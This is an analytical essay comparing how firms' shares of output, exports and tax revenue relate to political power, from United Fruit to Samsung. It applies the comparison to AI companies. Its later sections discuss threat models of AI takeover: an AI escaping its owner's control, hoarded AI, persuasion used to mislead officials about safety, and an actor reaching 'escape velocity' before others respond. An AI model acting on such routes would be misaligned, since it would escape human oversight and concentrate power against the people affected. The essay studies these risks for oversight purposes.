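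The country chapters allow a comparison of one company across six economies, mostly with 1955 figures. The output figure for Panama is very rough, and the one for Guatemala is an estimate. In Guatemala, the company's contribution equaled 10% of farm output, or about 3% of the economy if farming made up a third of it.

| Country | Share of national output | Share of exports or foreign exchange | Share of central government revenue |
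|---|---|---|---|
| Honduras | About 10% | 35% | Almost 10% |
| Costa Rica | 8% | 44% | Over 10% |
| Panama | About 5% | 72% | 12% |
| Guatemala | About 3% | 14% | 2.5% |
| Ecuador | 0.7% | 9.5% | 2% |
| Colombia | 0.2% | 2% | 0.3% |

In Honduras the company employed only 2% of workers. But according to *Yes We Have Some Bananas*, fruit companies together paid about a fifth of all salaries in the mid-1950s, and foreign firms held back the growth of a local business elite. Visualizing the Americas describes how governments short of money had given away their most fertile land in return for promised railways.

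Banana companies also changed who governed Honduras. In 1911 Samuel Zemurray, who ran a rival to United Fruit, paid for an armed expedition that helped return a former president to power, and then received land and tax concessions. He later sold his company to United Fruit and became United Fruit's head. In 1975 American regulators found that its successor, United Brands, had paid a Honduran official $1.25 million to get the export tax on bananas cut. The Honduran army removed the president soon afterwards.

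Guatemala is the more famous case, although the company's share there was lower on every measure than in Honduras, Costa Rica or Panama. In 1952 President Jacobo Árbenz began a land reform that took much of the company's unused land. Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer's *Bitter Fruit* (1982) reports that his government offered about $3 an acre, the value the company had declared for tax, while the US State Department demanded about $75. In June 1954 a small force armed and trained by the CIA invaded Guatemala, the Guatemalan army refused to fight for Árbenz, and he resigned. The new government gave the land back to the company.

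Historians disagree about how much United Fruit influenced the American decision to overthrow Árbenz. Schlesinger and Kinzer stress the company's lobbying in Washington and its ties to the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, and his brother Allen, who ran the CIA. Both brothers had worked for a law firm that represented the company. Piero Gleijeses, in *Shattered Hope* (1991), argues that American officials mainly feared communist influence on Árbenz. A Guatemalan communist leader told him that the United States would have overthrown the government even if Guatemala had grown no bananas.

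United Fruit's lobbying probably made the coup more likely, but there is fairly strong evidence that the company didn't direct American policy. Days after Árbenz fell, the Justice Department sued it for monopolising the banana trade, which a government working for the company would hardly have done. In 1958 United Fruit agreed to give up part of its business.

United Fruit had more power inside Guatemala than its 3% share of output suggests. It owned 42.6% of the railway that linked the Pacific plains to the main port on the Atlantic. In 1936 the government released the company from a promise to build a Pacific port that would have bankrupted the railway, so coffee growers kept sending their crop some 300 miles by rail to the Atlantic. United Fruit paid the railway $60 for each car of bananas, while competitors paid $130. May and Plaza think part of the discount was fair, because the company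 supplied its own cars and assembled its own trains, but they say it should have sold its stake in the railway years earlier.

### Union Minière and Standard Oil

Union Minière, a Belgian company, mined copper and cobalt in Katanga, the richest province of the Belgian Congo. Eleven days after the Congo became independent in June 1960, the provincial leader Moïse Tshombe declared Katanga a separate state. Union Minière paid its taxes to him instead of to the Congolese government, and the money helped pay for his administration and foreign mercenaries. Historians commonly estimate that the whole province, not just the company, provided around half of the Congo's public revenue.

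Belgian troops and officials also supported Tshombe. He controlled the land around the company's mines, so refusing to pay him would have been risky. But by paying his government rather than the Congolese one, the company helped the breakaway state survive. No country recognised Katanga, and United Nations troops ended the secession in January 1963. The Congolese government took over the company's mines at the start of 1967.

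Standard Oil refined roughly 90% of the country's oil around 1900 but made up only a small part of the American economy. Its profits in 1906 were about $83 million, less than 0.3% of that year's GDP of about $30 billion. Its value added, which also includes wages and depreciation, was probably well under 1% of GDP.

Standard Oil's political spending did not prevent its break-up. John Archbold, who ran the company day to day, testified in 1912 that it had given $125,000 to the Republican campaign of 1904. Theodore Roosevelt won that election for the Republicans, and his administration sued the company two years later. In 1908 the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst published letters revealing Archbold's payments to Senator Joseph Foraker, which ended Foraker's career. The Supreme Court ordered the break-up in 1911, and Standard Oil split into 34 companies. The government also did not tax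 company profits when it sued, so it didn't have to worry about losing that revenue.

### Samsung and Nokia

Popular figures for Samsung's share of South Korea's economy are too high. SamMobile reports that Samsung Group's sales of 331 trillion won made up 13% of the country's GDP in 2024. Lee gives 18% for the first half of 2018 in *Samsung Group's Significant Impact on the Korean Economy*. *Korea's top 4 conglomerates take up 40% of GDP in 2023* (The Korea Times, 2024) gives a combined figure for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and LG. All three divide sales by GDP, which overstates the share because sales include the cost of inputs bought from other firms, while GDP counts only value added.

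Comparing the groups' sales with national sales gives a much smaller share. OECD's *Reforming the large business groups to promote productivity and inclusion in Korea* (2018) puts the 30 largest groups at 32% of national sales. Those 30 include the four groups, so the four can't have a larger share, and the gap is too wide for the difference in years to explain. At the ratios of value added to sales that De Grauwe and Camerman found, 25% to 35%, Samsung Group's value added in 2024 was about 3% to 5% of GDP. KED Global's *Samsung Electronics creates $216 bn social wealth in 2022* (2023) gives about 10% for the electronics company alone, but that includes its payments to other companies and to households around the world.

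The AI boom has since made Samsung much larger. Analysts expect Samsung Electronics to make an operating profit of 385 trillion won in 2026, according to Prokerala's *Samsung, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). That equals 15% of South Korea's 2024 GDP, a fair comparison because profit is part of value added. Samsung's actual share is probably around a tenth, because GDP has grown since 2024 and the company earns some of its profit in foreign factories. Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026) gives a combined figure of 638 trillion won for Samsung and the other large chipmaker, SK hynix, up from 91 trillion in 2025.

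Chips made up almost half of South Korean exports in October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026), but that figure covers the whole industry. Tax figures are available for individual companies. Samsung Electronics paid 3.99 trillion won in corporate tax in the first half of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 bil. in H1* (2026). That is 1.8% of all national taxes in those months, which The Korea Times' *Semiconductor boom puts Korea on track for record high tax revenue* (2026) puts at 223 trillion won. Samsung's share will rise sharply, because its first-half payments were mostly for 2025. Analysts at KB Securities expected Samsung and SK hynix to pay at least 50 trillion won more in August.

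Samsung's chairman, Lee Kun-hee, received a suspended sentence in 1996 for bribing a former president and a pardon the next year. A court convicted him of tax evasion in 2008, and the government pardoned him again in 2009 so he could help with South Korea's bid for the Winter Olympics. His son, Lee Jae-yong, went to prison in 2017 for bribing a close friend of President Park Geun-hye while he was trying to secure control of the group. An appeal court freed him, but he went back to prison in 2021. President Yoon Suk Yeol pardoned him in 2022, saying the country needed him to help overcome an economic crisis.

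These cases show influence rather than control. Courts convicted both men, and the scandal helped remove Park from office. The Council on Foreign Relations' *South Korea's Chaebol Challenge* explains that the state had helped the family-run groups grow through subsidies, loans and tax incentives, so influence ran in both directions. But the pardons are good evidence that a company's importance can lead to leniency. The 2022 pardon came when Samsung's share of GDP was far smaller than it is now.

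In 2000, the Finnish mobile phone maker Nokia had a share of its country's economy similar to Samsung's in 2024. According to *The role of Nokia in the Finnish Economy* (Ali-Yrkkö, 2001), Nokia accounted for 3.3% of Finland's GDP, 24% of its exports and 1.9 percentage points of its economic growth that year. It employed only 1.1% of Finnish workers but did more than 30% of the country's research and development. Ali-Yrkkö notes that Nokia's worldwide sales nearly matched the Finnish state budget, but rightly says that this comparison has no practical importance.

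Nokia's political influence is harder to find. HedgeNordic's *Nokia* (2016) claims that the company persuaded Finland to change laws and sign treaties, and that it once paid 23% of all corporate taxes. The clearest example is a 2009 law, nicknamed "Lex Nokia", that let employers examine records of their staff's email traffic. The newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* reported that Nokia had threatened to leave Finland if parliament rejected the law. Nokia denied making the threat. The law was a minor gain for a company that size, and there were no bribery convictions or pardons like Samsung's.

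Finns worried more about Nokia leaving. Foreigners owned more than 90% of its shares, and only 1.47% of its sales were in Finland, according to an article reposted by Global Policy Forum. Finland's economic growth fell from 5% in 2000 to 0.7% in 2001 as Nokia's growth slowed.

### Which share tracks political power

| Firm and country | Share of GDP by value added | Share of exports | Share of government revenue | Owner | Political outcome |
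|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Fruit, Honduras, 1951–55 | About 10% | 35% | Almost 10% | Foreign | Concessions, and a successor's bribe in 1975 |
| United Fruit, Guatemala, 1955 | About 3% (estimate) | 14% | 2.5% | Foreign | American-backed coup in 1954, land returned |
| Union Minière, Congo, 1960 | – | – | Around half for all of Katanga | Foreign | Funded a secession that failed |
| Standard Oil, United States, 1906 | Under 1% (estimate) | – | No federal profits tax | Domestic | Broken up in 1911 |
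| Samsung, South Korea, 2024 | 3–5% (estimate) | – | – | Domestic family control | Convictions and pardons |
| Samsung Electronics, South Korea, 2026 | Around 10% (forecast) | Under half | 1.8% (first half) | Domestic family control | – |
| Nokia, Finland, 2000 | 3.3% | 24% | Perhaps 3% | Mostly foreign shareholders | One disputed law |

Share of GDP predicts outcomes poorly. Guatemala, South Korea in 2024 and Finland each had a firm with roughly 3% to 5% of output, but the outcomes ranged from a coup to a disputed law about email. Share of exports is no better a predictor, since Nokia's was higher than United Fruit's in Guatemala. The estimate of Nokia's share of revenue is based on the assumption that corporate taxes were about an eighth of all Finnish taxes.

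Of the three shares, government revenue comes closest to measuring a firm's influence. In Katanga the company's taxes helped determine whether a new state could survive, and in Honduras a large taxpayer faced a poor government. But revenue doesn't capture the company's influence in Guatemala, which depended on its railway and Washington's support. The owner column explains how a firm used its influence rather than how much it had. Foreign firms could seek help from a government abroad, while Samsung and Standard Oil had to deal with their own courts and politicians. Independent courts probably mattered more than any of the three shares, though a table of seven famous companies can't prove it.

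These national shares are much smaller when converted into shares of GWP. United Fruit's value added in Honduras was about $21 million a year, or 0.005% of American GDP in 1955 and an even smaller share of GWP. It was far too small to reach any workable global threshold, as was the East India Company before Plassey. Samsung Electronics' forecast profit is about $284 billion, or 0.22% of GWP. This puts it in the Windfall Clause's lowest bracket but below Valenti's starting point.

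The conversion can also understate a firm's control. United Fruit owned land and paid wages in Honduras, so national statistics recorded its size. It also owned land in Guatemala, which the government could seize. An AI company could do a tenth of a small country's work from data centres abroad. Its value added there, its share of the country's exports and perhaps its taxes would be close to zero, and the country would have no mine or plantation to nationalise.

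A company with a tenth of world output would also face fewer opponents larger than itself, since only the United States and China would be larger. A larger power eventually checked both foreign firms that backed a change of government. American courts forced United Fruit to shrink, and United Nations troops ended the secession that Union Minière had helped to fund. But a company with a tenth of world output would have to influence many governments at once, while United Fruit could concentrate on a few small ones.

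### Studies of firm size and influence

The economist Luigi Zingales argues in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017) that market power and political power reinforce each other. A firm with little competition has more money to spend on politics and more to lose from a change in the rules, so it buys influence and uses it to keep competitors out. He calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the bankers who came to rule Florence. He thinks the danger depends on factors such as campaign finance laws, independent courts and a free press, which fits the contrast between Samsung and Nokia.

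Research on lobbying supports the part about size. *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (2014), by William Kerr, William Lincoln and Prachi Mishra, followed listed American companies from 1998 to 2006. Only about a tenth lobbied in a given year, mostly the larger ones. A company that lobbied one year had a 92% chance of doing so the next, which suggests that starting to lobby is expensive. *Political Power and Market Power*, by Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti, matched American mergers from 1999 to 2017 with lobbying records and found that lobbying spending tended to rise after a merger. The mergers may not have caused the rise, since a firm might merge and lobby for the same reason.

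Estimates of how much firms gain from lobbying are less believable. *Lobbying and Taxes* (2009), by Brian Kelleher Richter, Krislert Samphantharak and Jeffrey Timmons, compared American firms' lobbying with the tax they paid the following year. It found that spending 1% more on lobbying lowered a firm's tax rate by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. If that held for larger increases, a firm paying 30% could eliminate its tax bill by spending 19% to 60% more on lobbying. The effect can't hold for increases that large, or every firm would make them.

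Mara Faccio's *Politically Connected Firms* (2006) covers 20,202 listed companies in 47 countries. She counted a company as connected if a large shareholder or top manager was a minister, a member of parliament or close to a leading politician. The 541 connected companies were 2.7% of the sample but made up nearly 8% of its market value, so the average connected company was about three times as large as the average company. Share prices rose by about 1.4% when a company gained a new connection, and by about 2.3% when one of its large shareholders or top managers entered politics.

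Political connections are worth far more to companies in some countries than in others. In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), Raymond Fisman tracked the share prices of 79 Indonesian companies during six rumours about President Suharto's health. The shares of companies close to Suharto fell furthest, and Fisman estimated that connections accounted for up to a quarter of these companies' value. He and several colleagues later applied a similar method to companies with ties to the American vice-president Dick Cheney and found that the ties were worth nothing.

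Anyone who argues that money reliably buys power also has to explain why companies spend so little on politics. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of campaign donations and votes in the US Congress. In about three quarters of the cases, donations had no significant effect or seemed to have the opposite of the expected effect. In *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch compared companies that had donated to narrow winners with those that had donated to narrow losers, and found no gain for the winners' donors.

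But donations are only one way to influence a government, and the least secret. These studies would miss an official who protects a large employer without receiving anything. They still weaken the claim that the circle is automatic. So does the US government's breakup of the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1984, when it had about a million employees. Better evidence for Zingales comes from Italy. *Connecting to Power* (2023), by Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Francesca Lotti, matched employment records from 1993 to 2014 with a register of local politicians. It found that market leaders were more likely than smaller rivals to employ politicians, and less likely to innovate.

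### Oil, taxes and the need for citizens

80,000 Hours raises a different worry, that governments could stop depending on their citizens. Even a selfish government now has an economic reason to keep its people healthy and reasonably content, because they work and pay taxes. If automation made most people's work unnecessary and AI companies supplied nearly all public revenue, that reason would disappear, even if elections continued. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a hypothetical scenario in which AI companies pay most federal taxes by 2032.

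Oil offers the closest comparison. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to estimate that oil lowers the democracy score of a country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. One of his explanations is that governments with oil money can tax their citizens lightly and so face less pressure to answer to them. Kevin Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) used the size of oil discoveries instead of reliance on exports, since discoveries depend partly on geological luck. Finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq had, left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its earlier trend after three decades.

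Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Because countries with oil differ from others in many ways, Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, and found no sign that oil made countries less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit. If Andersen and Ross are right, whether the government collects the money from a resource matters more than how much the resource earns.

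A government would have to tax AI companies very heavily to rely on them for revenue. The United States collected about $5.2 trillion in federal revenue in the 2025 fiscal year. At the current 21% tax rate on company profits, AI companies would need $12.4 trillion in profits to supply half of that, which is 38% of American GDP and nearly 10% of GWP. At a 50% rate, they would need $5.2 trillion, or 16% of American GDP.

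A mild version of this is happening in South Korea. The government expects to collect 216.7 trillion won in corporate tax and 180 trillion in income tax in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* (2026). Corporate tax would exceed income tax for the first time since 2012, mainly because of the two chipmakers. So far, the state still relies heavily on taxes from its citizens. Income tax and value-added tax together should supply half of all national tax revenue in 2026, according to figures in Xinhua, and income tax is growing partly because chip workers are getting large bonuses.

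The Korean government has become more exposed to two companies' profits. Corporate tax revenue fell from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion in 2024, when the chip market slumped, and the state ran short of money. The Korea Herald's *OECD warns of rising shock exposure* (2026) reports the OECD's view that dependence on chips makes output and tax revenue volatile. The government plans a Future Fund to save in good years, much as some oil producers do.

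Oil states usually own the oil in the ground, while private companies own the leading AI models and can move some of their business abroad. A government that relied on those companies might need its citizens less, but the companies would gain the kind of power over it that Union Minière had in 1960, when it could choose which government to pay.

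## Whether danger could arrive before the share rises

United Fruit and Samsung each had a visible share of an economy before they had much influence over its government. With AI, the influence could come first. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, argued that people could lose control of events before AI had any noticeable effect on gross world product (GWP). If he is right, a company's share of GWP could look harmless until it was too late to act.

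### Two effects with different delays

Kokotajlo was criticising AI researchers who use economic growth to judge when transformative AI has arrived and how suddenly. He cares instead about the "point of no return", the day when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. His argument has four steps:

1. Faster growth in world output would be an effect of better AI. Other causes, such as fusion power, are unlikely to produce it within 20 years.
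2. A point of no return would also be an effect of better AI.
3. The two effects may require different abilities, and each would follow those abilities after its own delay.
4. The delay before a point of no return may well be shorter.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. To speed up the economy, companies have to design products, test them, build factories and displace established firms, whereas a political faction could use the same AI immediately. Economic research on earlier technologies gives this argument some support. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's textbook *The Economics of Growth* explains that steam engines and computers required costly reorganisation, so new technologies of this kind may lower output before they raise it.

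The first step is open to challenge because better models need more computing power, and a company might need large sales to pay for it before it could build a dangerous model. But investors can pay in advance. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That is more than a year's sales at its third-quarter rate.

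Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up, and says only that anyone who expects the two together has to explain why. He was criticizing total world output as a measure, and his objection is slightly weaker against one company's share, which can rise sooner than the total because the company can take sales from others. But a company that used its best AI for politics instead of products would raise neither its share nor total output.

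### Routes that bypass the economy

One of Kokotajlo's routes is a political or military takeover. An AI that cost $1 million a day to run would be too expensive for almost every job, but a single copy might be enough to guide a political faction. Running it would cost $365 million a year, or 0.0003% of GWP.

Great powers in a cold war might also hoard their best AI for their own use. Technology that could have sped up growth would then never reach the market.

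Persuasion is a third way danger could arrive before the share rises. AI tools might make it so hard for people to agree on what is true that they could no longer deal with the risks of AI. Weaker persuasion would be enough for an AI, or a company that dismissed the risks, to convince officials that a flawed safety method worked. Kokotajlo thinks this would be easier than speeding up the world economy, because few people currently work on the problem.

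Some of these routes have little to do with concentration. Persuasion tools could ruin public debate without putting anyone in charge, and an AI that escaped its owner's control would take power from the owner too. We shouldn't expect a measure of a company's size to detect either danger. Takeover and hoarding are fairer tests of the measure, because a company or government could gain enormous power by either while its share of GWP stayed the same.

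### The conquistadors

Kokotajlo's evidence that a small force can quickly take over a much larger society comes mainly from the Spanish and Portuguese conquests. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, and took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1521. Kokotajlo guessed that Cortés started with less than 1/100,000 of the region's income. Francisco Pizarro then captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa even though an army of some 40,000 was nearby, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*.

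Disease is the most common objection. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* credits smallpox, which killed thousands in Tenochtitlán, as much as Spanish arms and strategy for the city's fall. Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had cut Aztec strength by 90%, Cortés would still have beaten an opponent about 1,000 times the size of his own force. A critic answered that a society that loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its strength, because nobody is left to give orders. Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to periods of chaos for a time, but dropped the limit after reading three history books on the conquests.

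He also has a case in which disease played no part. *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, his essay on the conquests, describes how Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean to shut other traders out. The essay overstates Afonso's success when it says he completed the plan by 1513. He failed to take Aden that year, and merchants kept trading through the Red Sea. He also didn't conquer the large states behind the ports.

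Local allies are a bigger problem for the comparison. Tens of thousands of Indigenous soldiers fought the Aztecs alongside Cortés, and Pizarro exploited divisions among the Incas, so neither small band won alone. Kokotajlo attributes this to diplomatic skill, and thinks an AI could likewise work through people who followed its advice. That is a fair reply, but it implies that an analyst judging a company's power would need to count everyone who might act with it, and the company's share of output leaves them out.

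The cases are also selected for success. Kokotajlo says the conquistadors had few failures to set against their successes, but Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. The conquests are good evidence that a tiny force can sometimes win, but poor evidence of how often that happens.

### European expansion before 1700

Kokotajlo also argues from the timing of European conquest. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output grew much faster only later, and the rise became steep around 1850. Someone waiting for that acceleration would have seen it only after much of the world had lost its independence.

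A critic replied that growth had already sped up in some of the countries doing the expanding. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, but by 0.39% between 1500 and 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened his case and agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better guide than world output.

Spain fits his argument better than Britain does. By the critic's figures, Spain had about 1.6% of the world's people in 1500 and 1.4% in 1700, although it conquered an empire in between. Population is a crude stand-in for output, and the figures leave out the colonies. Counting the colonies would raise Spain's share a great deal, but only after the conquests.

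In a later review, Kokotajlo said he still stood by the argument and referred back to it constantly. He thought most of the risk from AI came from scenarios in which the point of no return comes before growth speeds up. He had also discussed the argument with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who wasn't convinced.

### Why growth might give warning

Christiano expects weaker AI to transform the economy before the most dangerous AI exists. In 2018 he predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He calls this a slow takeoff, although doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, against about 3% now. If output were growing that fast, people would already be alarmed about AI.

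Paul Christiano expects a slow takeoff mainly because people usually manage to build a worse version of a technology first, and a slightly worse version of transformative AI would have almost as large an effect. He names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He also told Kokotajlo that AI products will take far less time to develop than past products, so companies could spread them through the economy before much better versions appeared. Even so, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

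*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a forum post, points out that AI could improve steadily for years while it was too small a part of the economy to notice. A reply, evidently Christiano's, gives an example in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which raises the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Over the four years before that year, AI grew from 1/81 of human output to matching it, so the total rose from 1.01 to 2. Ordinary growth in human output would make that a full doubling.

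For any growth factor *g* above 2, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces 1/(*g* − 2) times as much as people do. The table leaves out growth in human output.

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI's share of world output when the one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the four years before |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 67% | 2.9-fold |
| 3 | 50% | 2.0-fold |
| 4 | 33% | 1.5-fold |
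| 10 | 11% | 1.1-fold |

If AI output grew tenfold a year, AI would add only about 12% to world output over those four years, which ordinary growth could match. AI's share would go from 1.2% to 11% to 56% in two years, so annual statistics would show only two values between 1% and 50%. These figures cover all AI, so any one company's share would be smaller.

People and AI may also produce more together than they would separately, which would bring the economic effects forward. According to the reply, there is perhaps a 30% chance that one such effect, AI's difficulty with long tasks, would by itself guarantee a slow takeoff. Another commenter thinks these gains will be negligible because of Amdahl's law, since the human part of a job would hold back the rest. In the same reply, the estimated chance of a fast takeoff rises from 30% to 40–50%, mostly in cases close to the boundary. The side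 that expects a warning therefore thinks one is only slightly more likely than not.

### What the figures for late 2026 support

According to the same reply, the biggest question is probably how much revenue AI will generate before transformative AI. Tens of trillions of dollars a year would make a slow takeoff very likely, while tens or hundreds of billions would leave open whether takeoff would be slow.

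You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and went from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion in November. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of that month, according to Hindustan Times, which brings the total to about $131 billion, or 0.1% of GWP.

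OpenAI's figure comes from unnamed sources, and Reuters couldn't verify it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. But Reuters had separately reported $50 billion for September, so the nearly $70 billion that Axios reported that month looks much too high.

These growth rates fall on both sides of Christiano's boundary. From the start of the year to August, combined revenue grew at an annualized rate of more than sixfold, which would leave little time for a four-year doubling. From August to November the rate was only about 2.4-fold, which would leave plenty of time. Revenue isn't output, and neither rate is likely to last for years, so these figures are weak evidence either way.

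Christiano argued in 2023 that high AI revenue was evidence against a fast takeoff. He reasoned that anyone expecting a fast takeoff had to allow that AI might earn anything from $10 million to $10 trillion a year before growth exploded. If the six factors of ten in that range were equally likely, revenue of $100 billion would rule out four of them, and a person who had put the chance of a fast takeoff at a third would lower it to a seventh.

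A critic replied that expecting a fast takeoff does not imply such a range. Translation alone was a $60 billion industry, so people on both sides should have expected ordinary AI to earn billions. The critic seems right about the lower end of the range. But sales of $100 billion are some evidence that companies can put imperfect AI to work quickly, as Christiano expects.

Adoption data suggests the same. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the number of customers bringing Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September. These customers include over 30% of the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest listed companies, according to Cyprus Mail.

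Measured output supports neither side yet. Forecasters expect American growth of 2.6% in 2026 and less in 2027. Even a doubling of output in eight years, which Christiano expects before a doubling in two, would need growth of about 9% a year. If Kokotajlo is right, growth would look normal until the point of no return, but it would also look normal in a world without dangerous AI, so normal growth isn't evidence for or against his view. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is slightly better evidence for him. In early 2026 the government was worried about what Anthropic's AI might refuse to do, when the company's annualised sales were only about 0.015% of GWP, although the government still won the September ruling.

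### Power against the speed of response

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* offers a way to decide when fast growth in power makes a given share dangerous. It compares an actor's power and how fast it is growing with the combined power of everyone threatened and how readily they would act together. The actor reaches escape velocity if its power becomes self-sustaining before they respond.

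The post doesn't put numbers on this. As an illustration, suppose two companies each produce 5% of GWP, or $6.4 trillion. One took ten years to grow from 0.5%, and the other took one. Relative to everyone else's output, the slow company's has grown by 26% a year, while the fast company's has multiplied 10.5-fold in one year. The table shows their shares if they keep up the same pace until others respond.

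| Time others take to respond | Company that took ten years | Company that took one year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.6% | 15% |
| 1 year | 6.2% | 36% |
| 5 years | 15% | More than 99.9% |

The US government's case against Standard Oil took five years from the lawsuit to the break-up. If a response took as long here, the rest of the world would still be producing nearly six times as much as the slow company when it came. The fast company would have passed half of GWP after 15 months.

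Rivals are unlikely to devote all their output to the response. If they could use only a fifth of it, the fast company would outmatch them in about seven months and the slow one in nearly six years. A 5% share is therefore a reason to act immediately in the fast company's case, but it leaves years for ordinary lawmaking in the slow one's.

The weakest part of the case is its assumption that the fast company can keep growing. Davidson's argument about outgrowing the world shows how much equipment a company would have to build to do it. If the fast company stopped at 5%, it would be no more dangerous than the slow one. The slow company isn't entirely harmless either, since ten years is long enough to win over ministers and make customers dependent.

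The post's historical examples fit the model only partly. It cites the alliance of the United States and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany as proof that bitter enemies will unite against a common threat. But the Soviet Union joined the war against Germany only after Germany invaded it in 1941. An AI company that gained power through sales and lobbying might never give its rivals such a clear signal. In Mexico, many of the Aztecs' neighbours joined Cortés instead of opposing him.

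For now, Anthropic's rivals seem able to respond in time. The post describes Anthropic's run rate rising from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, and presents Meta's price cuts and an alliance of AI companies around open models as the start of a counterattack. OpenAI has also cut prices, which The Straits Times gives as one reason for OpenAI's recovery. If competitors slowed Anthropic down, they did it without a formal coalition. Anthropic's power isn't yet financially self-sustaining either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that it returned to an operating loss.

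In the comments on the escape-velocity post, its author adds that a faster transition makes a company more likely than a government to end up dominant. If OpenAI stayed level with Anthropic, the author would expect power to go instead to groups within the American government and a few critical groups of developers.

### What to read alongside the share

The rate of change is the easiest measure to add to the share, because anyone who has the share for two dates can calculate it. It is most useful for estimating how long an entity would take to reach a danger threshold at its present pace, which an analyst can compare with how long a government would need to stop it.

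The answer depends heavily on the period over which growth is measured. OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion, $6.7 billion and $10 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026), so it grew 18% in one quarter and 49% in the next. Sustained for a year, the first rate would nearly double revenue and the second would multiply it by about five. The company's run rate then stayed flat for two months. Measuring over a full year would smooth out these swings, but a year is most of the time available in the fast company's case.

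Growth rates also tend to overstate the danger when a company is small. Anthropic's revenue run rate grew ninefold in 2025 but was still below 0.01% of GWP at the end of the year. Price cuts distort growth rates in the other direction, because a company that cuts prices can spread through the economy faster than its revenue grows. Vinod Khosla argues that tokens are a better measure than revenue because OpenAI has cut its prices and is gaining share of tokens, though as an early investor in OpenAI he has an interest in that conclusion.

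Customers can become more dependent on an AI provider while its sales stay flat, so measuring dependence would add information that the share and its growth don't capture. Dependence is hard to measure because only the customers know how quickly they could replace a provider.

Evidence of force or political influence would have revealed some of the cases that output missed. The English East India Company had the legal right to make war almost a century before it conquered Bengal. For an AI company, similar signs would be contracts to run police, military or tax systems, and laws that officials weaken for its benefit. Such contracts are often public, but there is no public record when officials quietly avoid acting against the company.

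None of these would reliably detect hoarding. A company or government that kept its best AI for itself would have no sales of it and no customers depending on it. Inspectors or employees who could see what the AI was doing would be the most likely to notice, and estimating the AI workforce from its computing power would at least show what the owner could do. A company can use AI extensively inside its own business while its sales are tiny by world standards. Claude made more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, Financial Express reports, and Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees.

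Kokotajlo has suggested listing the skills that could give a group decisive power, such as persuasion or military planning, and measuring each one separately. Nobody has turned that into a working index. A reader of his argument proposed keeping economic power as an upper limit on the danger point instead. An entity with more than half of GWP could probably win by brute force without any special skill, so the danger point should be lower for an entity with such skills, by an amount that depends on abilities GDP doesn't measure.
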